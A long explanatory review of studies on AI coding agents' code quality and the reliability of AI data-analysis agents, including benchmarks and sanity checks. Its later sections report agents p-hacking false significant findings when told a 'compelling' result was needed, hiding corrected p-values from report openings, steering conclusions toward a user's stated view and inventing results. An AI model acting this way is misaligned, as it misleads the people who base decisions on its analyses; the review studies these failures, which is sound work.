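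The average active developer opened 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. To estimate how much of this increase came from AI, He and colleagues compared the change in developers' output after they started using AI with the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same (a difference-in-differences design). If adopters go from 20 to 30 pull requests while these coworkers go from 20 to 24, the estimated effect of AI is 6 of the extra 10. By this method, output rose about 12% when a developer started using AI and reached about 1.5 times its earlier level as the developer kept using it. The rest of the doubling came in early 2026 for all developers at once, and the data are not enough to determine how much of it was due to AI.

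The company's pull requests grew 3.1-fold while its reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%, overtaking human review shortly after the announcement. People also commented less often, leaving written comments on 39% of pull requests before the change and 21% afterwards, while the median reviewer's approvals without comment roughly doubled. The workload alone could explain this, though habit may also have played a part.

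Reverts stayed roughly flat as a share of all pull requests, declining slightly. He et al. also found that in the two weeks after merging AI-authored code, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than to open a new feature.

These results are good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but they don't rule out a slower decline. With three times as many pull requests, even a slightly lower revert rate means many more reverts in total. Bug fixes also became a larger part of the work. He and colleagues estimated that, at April 2026 levels of AI use, each developer's bug-fix pull requests had grown 2.6-fold and all pull requests 1.8-fold. They had no records of when the bugs arose, so the extra fixes may have been for old problems or for new AI-written code. They also identified fixes partly from titles, which AI tools write in a more uniform style than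 people do.

Code may be stable after a merge partly because reviewers put more work into it beforehand. *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (2026) reports a lower revert rate for AI-generated code than for human code. But reviewers had raised 1.92 times as many issues in the AI-generated code that had to be resolved before the merge. A team that stopped doing that work could not expect the revert rate to stay the same.

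### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers decide what counts as a fix. Rahman and colleagues applied Xia and Miller's design to 215 other projects and also found no clear difference in overall maintenance. Their result for corrective maintenance depended on how they labelled the commits. When they labelled most commits with keyword rules, the hazard ratio was 0.68, which would mean fewer fixes for agents' code. With an AI model's labels, it was 1.37, close to Xia and Miller's result. Neither ratio was significantly different from 1.

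Keyword rules can easily misclassify commits. One commit whose message began with "fix:" only changed code style so that an automated check would pass. The rules used by Rahman and colleagues often disagreed with human labels, whereas Xia and Miller had tested their own classifier on 100 commits and found very close agreement. The new analysis therefore makes the 46% figure seem less reliable, but doesn't refute it.

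Results can also depend on how the lines are weighted. *Will It Survive?* (2026), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, found that agents' lines lasted longer than human lines when every pull request counted equally (hazard ratio 0.83), but the difference was no longer significant when every line counted equally. Counting every line equally lets a few huge pull requests dominate the result, and one of them contained about 42% of all the lines from Devin.

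Other studies trace each bug from its fix to the change that may have caused the bug. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found bug-causing commits slightly less often in agents' pull requests than in people's. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found that the last commit to the same file before a person's bug fix came from an AI less often than expected by chance. But the second paper counts only fixes by people, so it leaves out many of the bugs in agents' code if agents fix most of their own mistakes, as Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found.

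#### Differences between projects

Later commits can change a much smaller share of agents' code than of human code in one project, and a much larger share in another. In one project that Rahman and colleagues describe, later commits changed 17% of the agents' lines and 93% of the human lines. In another, the figures were 73% and 1%, although the agents had contributed only 30 lines.

Comparisons across projects can therefore mislead. Rahman and colleagues found that, across all projects, later commits changed lines in 52% of Devin's pull requests within 30 days, compared with 46% of people's. But within the 31 projects that had both, Devin's pull requests had lower odds of being changed. Differences between projects could also affect the revert rates. In Kraishan's data, about 71% of the agents' pull requests came from projects outside the 810 that supplied the human ones, so Codex's low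 revert rate may partly reflect which projects people use it in.

How a team works with agents may also matter. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) compared projects that had adopted agents as their first AI tool. Code complexity rose by 53% in projects with the least mature AI practices and by 27% in the others. Static-analysis warnings rose by 24% and 14% respectively, though the two groups may already have differed on warnings before they adopted agents.

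#### Differences between tasks

Agents might do well on some measures because people give them easier work. *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (2026) found changes that could break other code in 3.5% of agents' patches and 7.4% of people's. Agents may be more careful, or people may keep the riskier changes for themselves.

The available checks suggest that task type explains little of the difference in line survival. When *Will It Survive?* compared pull requests of the same type in the same project, such as fixes with fixes, the hazard ratio moved only from 0.83 to 0.87. But the types are broad. Correcting a typo and repairing a payment system both count as fixes, so agents may still have had the easier tasks within each type.

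#### Mislabelled code

Researchers rarely know for certain whether a human or an AI wrote a line of code. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) points out that people often mix AI-written and human-written code and don't always disclose their use of AI.

Many of these studies rely on AIDev, a public dataset that identifies agents' pull requests from signals such as branch names and bot accounts. Its labels seem fairly accurate. In an audit of 325 agent pull requests for *Will It Survive?*, the agent had made substantive changes in 89%, and a person had made all the substantive changes in 6%. Removing the pull requests known to be human barely changed the results. Conversely, Rahman and colleagues estimated that about 5.5% of the supposedly human pull requests showed signs of AI writing.

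Identifying agents was harder for Xia and Miller, who relied on the names, email addresses and signatures on individual commits. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that fewer than 2% of Codex's commits carry any such mark, since Codex commits under the developer's own account. Xia and Miller may therefore have counted much of Codex's code as human. The effect on their result is unclear, because Codex's code is reverted relatively rarely but needs relatively many follow-up fixes.

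#### Newer models

Differences between model generations can't explain most of the disagreement. The studies by Kraishan, Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, Cynthia and colleagues, and Rahman and colleagues all draw their agent pull requests from AIDev, which stops in the summer of 2025, so the agents come from the same period.

Xia and Miller's data run to May 2026 and the company's to April 2026, so both include stronger models. One shows more corrective maintenance for agents' code and the other shows no change in reverts. Together they show no clear trend. Models have improved since then, and today's agents could do considerably better. To find out, researchers would need to compare code from successive models in the same projects.

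#### Faults that appear late

A line may survive because it works or because nobody has found the fault in it yet. The evidence so far suggests that agents' faults don't take longer to surface than people's, which would have made agents' code look too good in studies with short follow-up periods. Half of the fixes that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found within 30 days came in the first week, and the gap between agents and people was present from the first day. Xia and Miller also found that the gap in bug fixes opened soon after the merge and then stayed about the same.

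In *Will It Survive?*, lines of code written by agents and by people changed at the same rate for the first two weeks. After 90 days, agents' lines changed more slowly, with a hazard ratio of 0.65. The slower rate is reassuring if people were using the code, but developers also leave code alone when nobody runs it or wants to edit it.

None of these measures would detect code that works but is hard to build on. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) gave four coding agents tasks that built on either agent-written or human-written code. The agents completed up to 13.1% fewer tasks when they started from agent-written code. The clearest warning signs were small differences, for example in how the earlier code checked its inputs and handled errors. The problems these differences cause may not appear until someone needs to extend the code. A controlled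 experiment cited by He and colleagues found no such disadvantage when developers extended code written with AI help, so people may cope with these differences better than agents do.

### Which results support a causal reading

Patel and colleagues' experiment is the best suited to showing cause and effect, because the researchers controlled whether each task started from agent-written or human-written code. But they tested agents on benchmark tasks, so the results can't show how much the effect burdens a team of human maintainers.

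The difference-in-differences studies support a more cautious causal reading. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) compared open-source projects that adopted coding agents with similar projects that had not. Adoption raised static-analysis warnings by about 18% and code complexity by about 39%. These increases also appeared in projects whose output had hardly grown, so a larger volume of code is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The method assumes that the two groups would have followed the same trend without agents. That assumption would not hold if, say, projects tended to adopt agents just as they began a hurried expansion.

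The company's results for individual developers depend on the same assumption. If it holds, using AI caused developers to open more pull requests, though the estimated increase varied considerably with the statistical method. The share of a developer's pull requests that were reverts did not rise after adoption, which is some evidence that AI didn't cause more reverts. The shift to automated review reached every developer at about the same time, so He and colleagues had no comparison group and could only describe the shift. Their comparisons of individual AI-authored pull requests with others are also only correlational, since developers may have used AI for safer changes.

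The other comparisons of agents' and people's code, including the 46% higher rate of corrective maintenance, are also correlations. Xia and Miller compared lines within projects and adjusted for the type of file, but they couldn't adjust for how hard each task was or how carefully someone had checked the result. Their finding about unreviewed merges has a similar weakness, because projects that skip review may also be short of time, have less experienced maintainers or use agents for rougher work, any of which could lead to more maintenance. To learn how much maintenance is prevented by review, researchers would have to choose at random which pull requests people review.

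## How reliable agents are at data analysis

Faulty code often crashes or draws a complaint, and the repair leaves a record that researchers can count. But a faulty analysis can run without an error, produce a tidy chart and lead to a bad decision that may never be traced back to the mistake. Analyses also rarely have tests that would catch such mistakes, because writing the test would require already knowing the answer.

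In *Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call it a silent failure when an agent finishes without raising an explicit error but its output is wrong or incomplete. They note that even when an error message appears, it often reflects a later symptom and gives little clue to which earlier step caused the problem.

### One question, five silent errors

Suppose a manager at the online shop asks an agent how much revenue returning customers brought in last quarter, and whether that is an improvement. The finance team counts customers as returning if they bought something before the quarter began, and leaves out cancelled orders. By those rules, that revenue was $400,000. The table shows a plausible error at each step of the analysis, with each error considered separately.

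| Step | What the agent does | What it reports |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of table | Uses a table of all orders placed, which includes $30,000 of cancelled orders from returning customers | $430,000 |
| Definition | Counts anyone who has ever ordered twice, which adds $60,000 from new customers who ordered twice within the quarter | $460,000 |
| Cleaning | Treats all guest orders, which have a blank customer number, as the orders of one very loyal customer, which adds $100,000 | $500,000 |
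| Model | Compares the quarter with the one before ($320,000), although sales rise every summer and the same quarter last year also brought in $400,000 | 25% growth, when there was none |
| Summary | Credits the loyalty scheme, although the analysis never compared members with other customers | A cause without evidence |

None of these errors would stop the program. The first three together give $590,000, which is 48% too high, and a manager who expected about half a million would have little reason to look further.

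Similar errors occur in real companies. *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang) describes an agent that OpenAI's employees use to analyse company data. It lists three common mistakes that can silently produce invalid results: joins that match many rows to many rows, filters applied at the wrong stage, and unhandled missing values. At the shop, joining orders to parcels would count an order twice if it went out in two parcels. One OpenAI employee spent a lot of time working out the differences between similar tables, some of which include logged-out users while others don't. The page also shows a query more than 180 lines long, and it isn't easy to confirm that a query like that joins the right tables and reads the right columns.

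An agent can also run the right query and misreport the result. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (Zhang, 2026) gives an example in which a database finds 343 matching accounts but returns only the first 100, along with the total. An agent that counts the returned rows will report 100. If 12 of those rows meet some further condition, the true count could be anywhere from 12 to 255, because the other 243 rows were not returned.

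Software can catch this mistake, since the total is in the database. But Zhang argues that no mechanism inside a data system can establish that a query represents what the user meant. If the agent and the finance team define "returning" differently, someone has to notice the difference or the agent has to ask.

### Questions with one right answer

Some data analysis questions have one right answer, such as what a company's revenue was last quarter, once the company has defined revenue. On others, such as whether a loyalty scheme raised revenue, competent analysts could choose different comparisons and reach different conclusions. Benchmarks mostly cover the first kind, and typically score an agent by running its query or program and comparing the result with a reference answer.

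The reference answer can be wrong too. *Argo-Bench* (2026) points out that a benchmark built on real data can measure only agreement with its annotators, because they have to solve the task themselves to write the answer key. One way to avoid this is to generate the records of a fictional company and compute the exact answers from them.

*The Era by Eon Benchmark* (2026) tested nine models on 33 questions about one generated company, with each model answering every question three times. On average, the models were right 39.6% of the time on questions that draw on more than one business system, 11.1% on rankings, 7.4% on questions about time and 3.7% on questions that need a chain of lookups. No model correctly calculated the median time to resolve a support ticket.

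Agents did far better in a follow-up, *Era by Eon* (2026), in which they could run code. The four strongest of the six models each answered 22 to 25 of 27 computable questions correctly (81% to 93%). The two papers used different sets of questions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of running code. The follow-up also gave each model only one attempt per question, so the differences among the top four mean little.

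The follow-up tested 12 agents on questions about specific customers, deals and salespeople. Two of the questions depended on company knowledge that they did not state, and the agents answered them correctly in 1 of 84 runs. An agent that lacks such knowledge can write correct code and still give the wrong answer, as in the definition row of the table above.

*SynthCorp* (2026) found the same weakness in a test of three models, including Claude Opus 5.5, on 256 tasks. When the models had only the schema, which lists a database's tables and columns, they failed whenever the business rules were recorded elsewhere. Giving them one retrieved document improved accuracy substantially. The stronger models did better at every level of access, and Opus's lead grew when the models could search in several steps. For the revenue question, a page with the finance team's definition might help as much as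 a better model.

High scores on older database benchmarks are weak evidence that an agent can do data analysis inside a company. *Argo-Bench* cites Spider 2.0-Snow, which has 547 questions across 152 databases, over a third of which are used for only one question each. In a company's data, one business event may involve ten or more tables, and different departments' figures have to agree. Some valuable tasks can't be done in SQL, the standard language for querying databases, and sometimes the data doesn't contain the answer.

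Reproducing a published result also has a right answer, and one agent is very good at it. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), Claude Code was correct on 93.4% of tasks and Codex on 62.1%. When counted by paper, the figures fall to 78.0% and 35.8%. These lower figures are more relevant to a long report, where one wrong number can undermine the conclusion.

### Data agents in daily use

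Evidence from production is much thinner for data analysis than for code. Public projects record what happens to agents' pull requests, but analyses mostly stay inside companies, which seldom record which decisions relied on a figure or whether anyone later found it was wrong.

ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Built Its Data Agent* reports that OpenAI's data platform had about 4,000 internal users and 90,000 datasets in May 2026. According to VentureBeat, a finance analyst who once needed hours to compare revenue across regions and customer groups now gets a chart from OpenAI's data agent in minutes. These figures describe scale and speed but don't measure how many of the charts are right.

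*BADGER* (2026) comes closer to measuring accuracy in production. It uses 150 questions from two live deployments, one in financial services and one in retail. Staff at Merkle, a marketing company, nominated questions from agent work they had already reviewed in routine quality checks. Each question had a correct, independently verified query and a table of the results it should return.

However, the aim was to test whether an automated scoring method agreed with human experts, and the staff chose questions to cover many areas of the business. A score on these 150 questions would therefore not be the error rate clients experience, which depends on how often they ask each kind of question. To estimate that rate, a company would need to draw questions at random from its agent's logs and pay an expert to answer each one.

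Many data agents built by researchers also had little contact with production use. Rahman, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Based Data Science Agents*, reviewed 45 systems and found that they rarely connected to live databases and that more than 90% lacked explicit trust and safety mechanisms. The review is over a year old, so it describes an earlier generation of agents.

### Questions that need judgement

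Human experts often disagree when they analyse the same data. In one study, 29 teams tested whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found significant evidence that they do, and nine did not. Such studies take months to organise, but agents can repeat an analysis thousands of times.

*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) reports 4,946 complete analyses by AI agents. Some used the football data, some used a trial of whether AI assistance makes coding tasks take longer, and the rest used US election surveys to test whether ideology and policy positions are more closely linked among people who watch more TV news. The researchers specified exactly which quantity to estimate from each dataset, so that agents could not disagree simply because they had measured different things. The agents chose how to clean the data, which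 variables to control for and which statistical method to use.

A separate AI model, the auditor, read the full record of each run and rejected those with serious flaws, such as invented results or an estimate of the wrong quantity. It passed 3,303 runs, or 67%. The rejection rate ranged from 18% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 48% for Qwen3 Coder.

The results still differed among the runs that passed. In the election data, some runs showed a positive effect of TV news and others a negative one. The differences came from ordinary choices, such as how many variables to control for and whether to combine several election years.

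Bertran and colleagues also varied the instructions. Some agents got a neutral prompt, some were told that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible, and others were told to look for analyses that supported it, with one version openly encouraging an aggressive search. Depending on the dataset, the share of runs that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher with the most aggressive prompt than with the sceptical one. Just describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible made a modest difference.

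The auditor caught part of this, rejecting 53% to 57% of the runs with instructions to look for support and 21% to 23% of the others. Removing the rejected runs narrowed the gap between prompts but did not close it. The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the four models under test, so "passed" means only that a run met that model's standards.

A person can exploit this variation without giving any agent a biased instruction. Suppose 30% of sound analyses of a question support a claim. Someone who runs ten independent agents has a 97% chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) of getting at least one analysis that supports it, and can show a client only that one, which could pass any review of its methods.

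More detailed instructions can reduce the disagreement. When Bertran and colleagues gave agents the documented method of one of the human teams from the football study, and let them deviate where they thought it necessary, the agents' estimates clustered around that team's original result. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) found that a single choice of method can account for nearly all the variance between agents, and that agents making the same choice differ little in how they carry it out. A manager who wants to know whether the loyalty scheme works could therefore ask the agent which choice matters most, and make that choice herself before seeing the results.

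It is less clear whether agents disagree in the same way as human experts. *When AI Analysts Disagree* reports that they disagree much as human teams do. But in *AI “Errors”*, Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026) had AI models repeat an experiment previously run with 164 human teams and found that the two distributions of results differed. A narrow spread among agents' results therefore does not show that human experts would agree.

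Running an agent only once can also mislead. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) tested six models and recommends running the same task many times, because runs with the same prompt and data can reach different conclusions. The models in that test couldn't see errors and revise their code, so agents that can do this may be more consistent.

### Agents that search for a significant result

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the observed one if there is no real effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is 0.05 or less. A single test chosen in advance will therefore produce a false positive about 5% of the time when there is no effect. Trying many analyses and reporting a significant one, known as p-hacking, makes false positives much more common. With 18 independent tests and no real effects, the chance of at least one false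 positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁸, or about 60%.

Bertran and colleagues cite *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?*, by Asher and colleagues, as showing that AI models can tailor an analysis's conclusions to what the researcher seems to want. Later experiments show how easily current agents can do this.

Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, simulated trials of an employment programme with 2,000 participants. The data covered nine outcomes, such as earnings and health, each measured after 6 and 12 months, and the programme had no effect on any of them. The researchers told each agent that the team needed a "compelling, defensible finding" to motivate its next study. The agents reported a significant result in the following shares of datasets:

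| Agent's model | False significant findings |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% |

The 18 outcomes alone gave the agents many chances to find a significant result, and the agents could also choose subgroups and control variables. Someone reviewing the final code might find nothing wrong with it, because the mistake was to choose the analysis after seeing the results, which the code doesn't show. In a related simulation, Gunsilius and colleagues reran the agents' chosen analyses on fresh data with no effects, and only about 4% to 6% came out significant, which is what chance alone should produce.

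Many agents adjusted their p-values for the number of tests they had run. Three of the four models did so for nearly all their significant findings, and GPT-6-Luna did so for 58%. But no agent submitted the adjusted value as the finding's p-value. The opening of the written report included the adjusted value for only 7% to 25% of significant findings, depending on the model, so a manager who reads only the opening would usually miss the correction.

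Whether agents behave this way can depend on the model and the task. Gunsilius and colleagues also gave agents the data from a classic study of minimum wages and employment in fast-food restaurants, and asked for the most statistically compelling finding. GPT-6-Luna was at least twice as likely to choose a particular measure of employment when that measure gave the most significant result. An AI reviewer still judged 98.5% of these analyses to be methodologically sound. Claude Sonnet 5.5 showed no such tendency on the same data, and in one run it declined to lead with the most striking of about 30 results. Yet the same model reported false findings in 74% of the simulated trials, so good behaviour on one task is weak evidence of good behaviour on another.

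Some kinds of steering have become less effective. When Gunsilius and colleagues told agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 to take an anti-immigration view, 13 of 18 found that immigration significantly reduced support for welfare. Of those told to take a pro-immigration view, 9 of 19 found that it significantly increased support. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant result that matched its assigned view. The gaps that Bertran and colleagues measured in older models may therefore have narrowed too. But GPT-6-Luna still produced false findings in 98% of the simulated trials, where the prompt asked only for something compelling.

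An agent's conclusion can also change even when its estimates barely change. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) had agents choose whichever of several defensible approaches gave the result closest to a hypothesis about immigration. Across 20 Claude Code runs with this instruction, 26.0% of estimates were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicted, compared with 18.7% without it. That difference could be chance, but the instruction reversed Claude Code's usual verdict on the hypothesis. A reader who compared the estimates with the verdict would notice the mismatch.

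Average accuracy can conceal the effects of prompts that encourage agents to find a particular result. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* repeated its tasks with such prompts, and overall accuracy did not fall for either Claude Code or Codex. But on tasks that were impossible because data or code was missing, Claude Code's rate of correctly saying so fell from 100% to 70%, and Codex's fell from 90% to 60%.

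### How people check an analysis

There is little research on how often working analysts catch errors in an agent's results. Small studies suggest that they miss errors in the analytical choices behind a result. In the experiment by Ma and colleagues, none of the participants whose analyses had label leakage noticed it, and the human reviewer of the business analytics agents approved database queries with the wrong filter. The output looked normal in both cases.

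AI help doesn't necessarily make people better at this kind of checking. *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) found that people with AI help did better than teams led by AI, but no better than people working without AI. The teams were assessing research reproducibility in general, so the study doesn't show how well any of them would find mistakes in an agent's analysis.

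A more demanding check is to redo the analysis. Andy Hall, a researcher, used AI to extend one of his papers in an hour, then compared the result with an extension done by hand (Grossmann 2026, *Can AI 'vibe research' replace social science?*). Redoing an analysis can expose a wrong table or filter that a reader of the finished report would never see. But it takes most of the time that delegation saved, so a team could do it for only a sample of its analyses. When a question needs judgement, a mismatch may mean only that two competent analysts made different choices.

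## Checking an analysis whose right answer is unknown

The manager at the online shop has no test for whether loyalty scheme members really spend more, but she can check whether the agent's answer depends on the right things. A conclusion that comes from the data should stay the same when she renames a column and disappear when she scrambles the data. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues, 2026) turned this idea into a procedure for yes-or-no questions.

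### Harmless changes and shuffled data

The agent gets a dataset and a question, and answers with a score from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). Rewolinski and colleagues run it many times, each time with one of five changes that shouldn't affect a competent analyst. They then repeat this after shuffling every column of the data separately. At the shop, shuffling would keep the same spending figures and number of loyalty members but pair them at random. This would remove any real link between membership and spending, so an agent that still answered yes would be wrong.

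| Change | Example at the shop | Failure it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Add irrelevant columns | A column of random numbers | The agent gets distracted |
| Replace column names with generic ones | "loyalty_member" becomes "feature3" | The agent relies on names and what it learned in training |
| Swap column names around | "loyalty_member" now heads the delivery dates | The agent trusts a misleading name |
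| Say that the answer is surely yes | "Members obviously spend more" | The agent agrees with the user |
| Say that the answer is surely no | "The scheme obviously makes no difference" | The agent agrees with the user |
| Shuffle the values in every column | Each customer gets a random spending figure | The agent finds a relationship in noise |

Swapping the names is the least harmless of the five changes. The written descriptions of the data stay the same, but a name that contradicts its description could mislead a human analyst too. In a separate test of where analyses diverge, this change tended to affect the agent's final conclusion most. Agents in that test were most consistent in choosing the main variables and least consistent in drawing the conclusion.

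### The Yes check and the Overlap check

The Yes check uses a method called the bootstrap to test whether the average score on the real data is reliably above 50. Given 100 scores, a computer draws 100 of them at random, allowing repeats, and averages them. It does this 10,000 times. The conclusion passes if the p-value, which is roughly the share of these averages that are 50 or lower, is below 0.05.

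The Overlap check compares the scores on real data with those on shuffled data. It fits a smooth curve to each set, with an area of 1 under each curve, and calculates

overlap = ∫ min(*f*real(*x*), *f*shuffled(*x*)) d*x*

At every score *x*, the formula takes the lower of the two curves, and the integral adds up the area beneath it. The result is 0 if the two sets of scores have nothing in common and 1 if they have the same distribution. A simplified version with three bands of scores shows how it works:

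| Score | Share of real-data runs | Share of shuffled-data runs | Smaller share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–33 | 10% | 70% | 10% |
| 34–66 | 30% | 25% | 25% |
| 67–100 | 60% | 5% | 5% |

The smaller shares add up to an overlap of 0.40. Rewolinski and colleagues require less than 0.2, so this agent would fail even though most of its real-data scores are high.

Together the checks give four possible verdicts:

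| | Overlap below 0.2 | Overlap of 0.2 or more |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes the Yes check** | The yes is stable | The yes may not come from the data |
| **Fails the Yes check** | There is some positive signal, but too little for a yes | Nothing supports a yes |

The bottom-left verdict can be misleading because the overlap coefficient ignores direction. An agent that firmly answered no on the real data and hesitated on the shuffled data would also get this verdict, even though it found no positive signal.

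### Results on 11 datasets

Rewolinski and colleagues tested OpenAI's Codex agent, running on GPT-5.2-Codex, with 11 datasets from published research. They ran each of the five changes 20 times on the real data and 20 times on the shuffled data, for a total of 200 runs per dataset.

| Question | Mean score, shuffled data | Mean score, real data | Overlap | Checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do better-looking instructors get better ratings? | 7.2 | 69.9 | 0.000 | Both |
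| Do humans lose more teeth before death than other primates? | 26.5 | 93.9 | 0.019 | Both |
| Do darker-skinned footballers get more red cards? | 23.2 | 64.3 | 0.052 | Both |
| Do age, sex and help affect how well chimpanzees crack nuts? | 30.4 | 70.0 | 0.069 | Both |
| Does gender affect mortgage approval? | 29.8 | 53.5 | 0.102 | Both |
| Do schools with fewer students per teacher do better? | 17.3 | 55.8 | 0.280 | Yes check only |
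| Do group size and location affect which capuchin monkeys win a contest? | 24.5 | 29.9 | 0.540 | Neither |
| Do people take fewer precautions against hurricanes with feminine names? | 21.1 | 27.6 | 0.549 | Neither |
| Does a simplified page layout help people with dyslexia read faster? | 24.6 | 21.4 | 0.681 | Neither |
| Does having children reduce extramarital affairs? | 30.5 | 20.5 | 0.746 | Neither |
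| Does children's reliance on others' choices vary with culture and age? | 31.9 | 34.5 | 0.842 | Neither |

Five conclusions passed both checks, five failed both, and one passed only the Yes check. But every dataset produced at least one yes, so a user who ran the agent once could have gotten a yes to any of the 11 questions.

The agent sometimes answered yes even on shuffled data, partly because it misread p-values. When asked whether having children reduces affairs, it calculated p-values of 0.78 and 0.87, which provide no evidence of a link, and still gave a score of 80. It also favoured the test with the strongest result. In the shuffled chimpanzee data, sex was linked to nut-cracking in one statistical model (p = 0.012), but age and help were not, and there were no links in another model. The agent called this a weak yes and gave it a score of 60.

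Simulations suggest that the checks respond to real signals. When Rewolinski and colleagues replaced the outcomes with pure noise, all 11 datasets failed both checks. As they added stronger signals, scores generally rose and overlap fell.

### The school question

The agent's scores on the school question averaged 55.8, with a standard deviation of 19.9. With 100 runs, the standard error of the average is about 2. The average is almost three standard errors above 50, so the conclusion easily passes the Yes check (p = 0.0016). But the overlap with the shuffled-data scores is 0.28, above the 0.2 threshold.

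The agent's average scores on real and shuffled data are almost 39 points apart, so it clearly responded to the real data. That makes the verdict in the table, that the yes may not come from the data, a little misleading here. The scores on shuffled data were mostly low, so most of the overlap probably comes from real-data runs that also scored low. The agent's main problem seems to have been that it couldn't settle on an answer.

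The mortgage question had a lower average, 53.5, but passed both checks because its overlap was 0.102. Both verdicts depend on the overlap threshold. At 0.3 the school question would have passed both checks, and at 0.1 the mortgage question would have failed one. A user who chooses the threshold after seeing the results could get whichever verdict she wanted.

The number of runs also affects the verdict. For eight of the 11 datasets, five to ten runs gave the same verdict as the full set of runs more than 95% of the time. On the school question, samples of fewer than about 50 runs agreed with the full set less than half the time. The mortgage verdict didn't settle until nearly all 100 real-data runs were included, so another 100 might have changed it. Very small samples can also look too convincing. If a user runs the agent three times and every score is above 50, every bootstrap average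 will be above 50, so the p-value will be tiny.

The agent isn't always the cause of an unstable answer. Three data scientists used the same scale to score the reports of the 29 human teams that had analysed the football data. They gave 76% of the human reports a score above 50, compared with 86% for the agent's runs, and the human scores were more spread out.

### Asking for a confidence estimate instead

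Asking an agent how stable a conclusion is would take much less computation than repeating the analysis many times. Rewolinski and colleagues had a second instance of the agent read each analysis and its code. They asked it to imagine 100 repeats with slightly different but reasonable decisions, and to estimate how many would give a higher score. They compared this estimate with the share of the other runs that scored higher.

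The estimates clustered between 30 and 70 whatever the run, although a good estimate for a run that scored higher than 95% of the others would be about 5. Their rank correlation with the true share (1 would mean a perfect ranking) was 0.34 on real data and 0.18 on shuffled data. The estimates were less informative on the shuffled data, where there was nothing to find and a user most needs a warning. GPT-5.2-Codex is no longer among the strongest models, and newer ones may judge this better.

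### Stable answers that are wrong

A conclusion can pass both checks and still be wrong. Suppose the shop's biggest spenders are the most likely to join the loyalty scheme. Every run will find that members spend more, and shuffling the columns will make the difference vanish. The agent's conclusion that the scheme *raised* spending would then pass both checks even if it were false. Shuffling can't distinguish misleading links from real ones because it removes both.

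The checks also don't measure whether an effect is large enough to matter. A school might want to hire teachers only if smaller classes make a substantial difference. To test for this, Rewolinski and colleagues replaced the shuffled data with data containing a weak signal that explained 1% of the variation in the outcome. With that comparison, the football and mortgage conclusions no longer passed both checks.

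An answer can also be stable because the model memorized it. Its training data may have included findings from these published datasets, and generic column names only partly hide the topic because the question still reveals it. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) tested for this on 18 biology questions, using one version of the data without the evidence for the right answer and another in which the evidence pointed to a different answer.

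Agents running on Claude models answered 95% of the questions correctly with the data and 83% without it. Only 41% of cases met a stricter standard, which required the agent to answer correctly, react when the evidence disappeared and follow the evidence when it reversed. In one run, Zhang and Li deleted the gene that was the correct answer. The agent noticed that the gene was missing but chose it anyway as "the only option left". On ten of the tasks, hiding the gene names raised the share of runs that followed the reversed evidence from 58% to 93%, which suggests that the models' prior knowledge was interfering with their use of the data.

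The manager could run a similar test by swapping the labels for members and non-members. If the agent still reports that members spend more, its answer doesn't come from her data.

### Running many defensible analyses

A multiverse analysis changes things that might affect the answer, unlike the sanity checks, which change things that shouldn't. The analyst lists the defensible choices at each step, runs many combinations and looks at how much the results vary. For example, three definitions of an active customer, two ways to handle guest orders, four sets of control variables and two time periods would give 3 × 2 × 4 × 2 = 48 analyses.

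People used to have to list these choices by hand. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) had agents generate the analyses instead. The agents studied whether immigration affects support for the welfare state, using the same survey data that 42 human teams had already analyzed for this question. Of the 60 agents, 20 had a pro-immigration outlook, 20 an anti-immigration outlook and 20 a neutral one. Each agent tried about 100 analyses. An AI reviewer then removed those with major errors, leaving 4,392.

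Of these analyses, 71% gave a negative estimate and the rest a positive one. The middle 95% of results ran from a strongly significant negative effect to a significant positive one. That range was 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval from a single analysis, so a reader of one report would have seen only a small part of the uncertainty.

The analyses also showed which choices affected the results. Those that measured how many immigrants live in a country tended strongly toward negative results, while those that measured how many arrive tended toward positive ones. Someone who knows the subject can then argue about which measure suits the question.

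Miao and colleagues also measure how unusual a reported result is among the alternatives:

*m* = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result at least as low, share with a result at least as high)

One human team reported a very strong negative effect. About 1.5% of the agents' analyses were at least as negative, so its *m*-value was 0.03. If the human teams' results were typical of the agents' analyses, 5% would have *m*-values below 0.05. Of the 897 results, 13.5% did, which is consistent with selective reporting.

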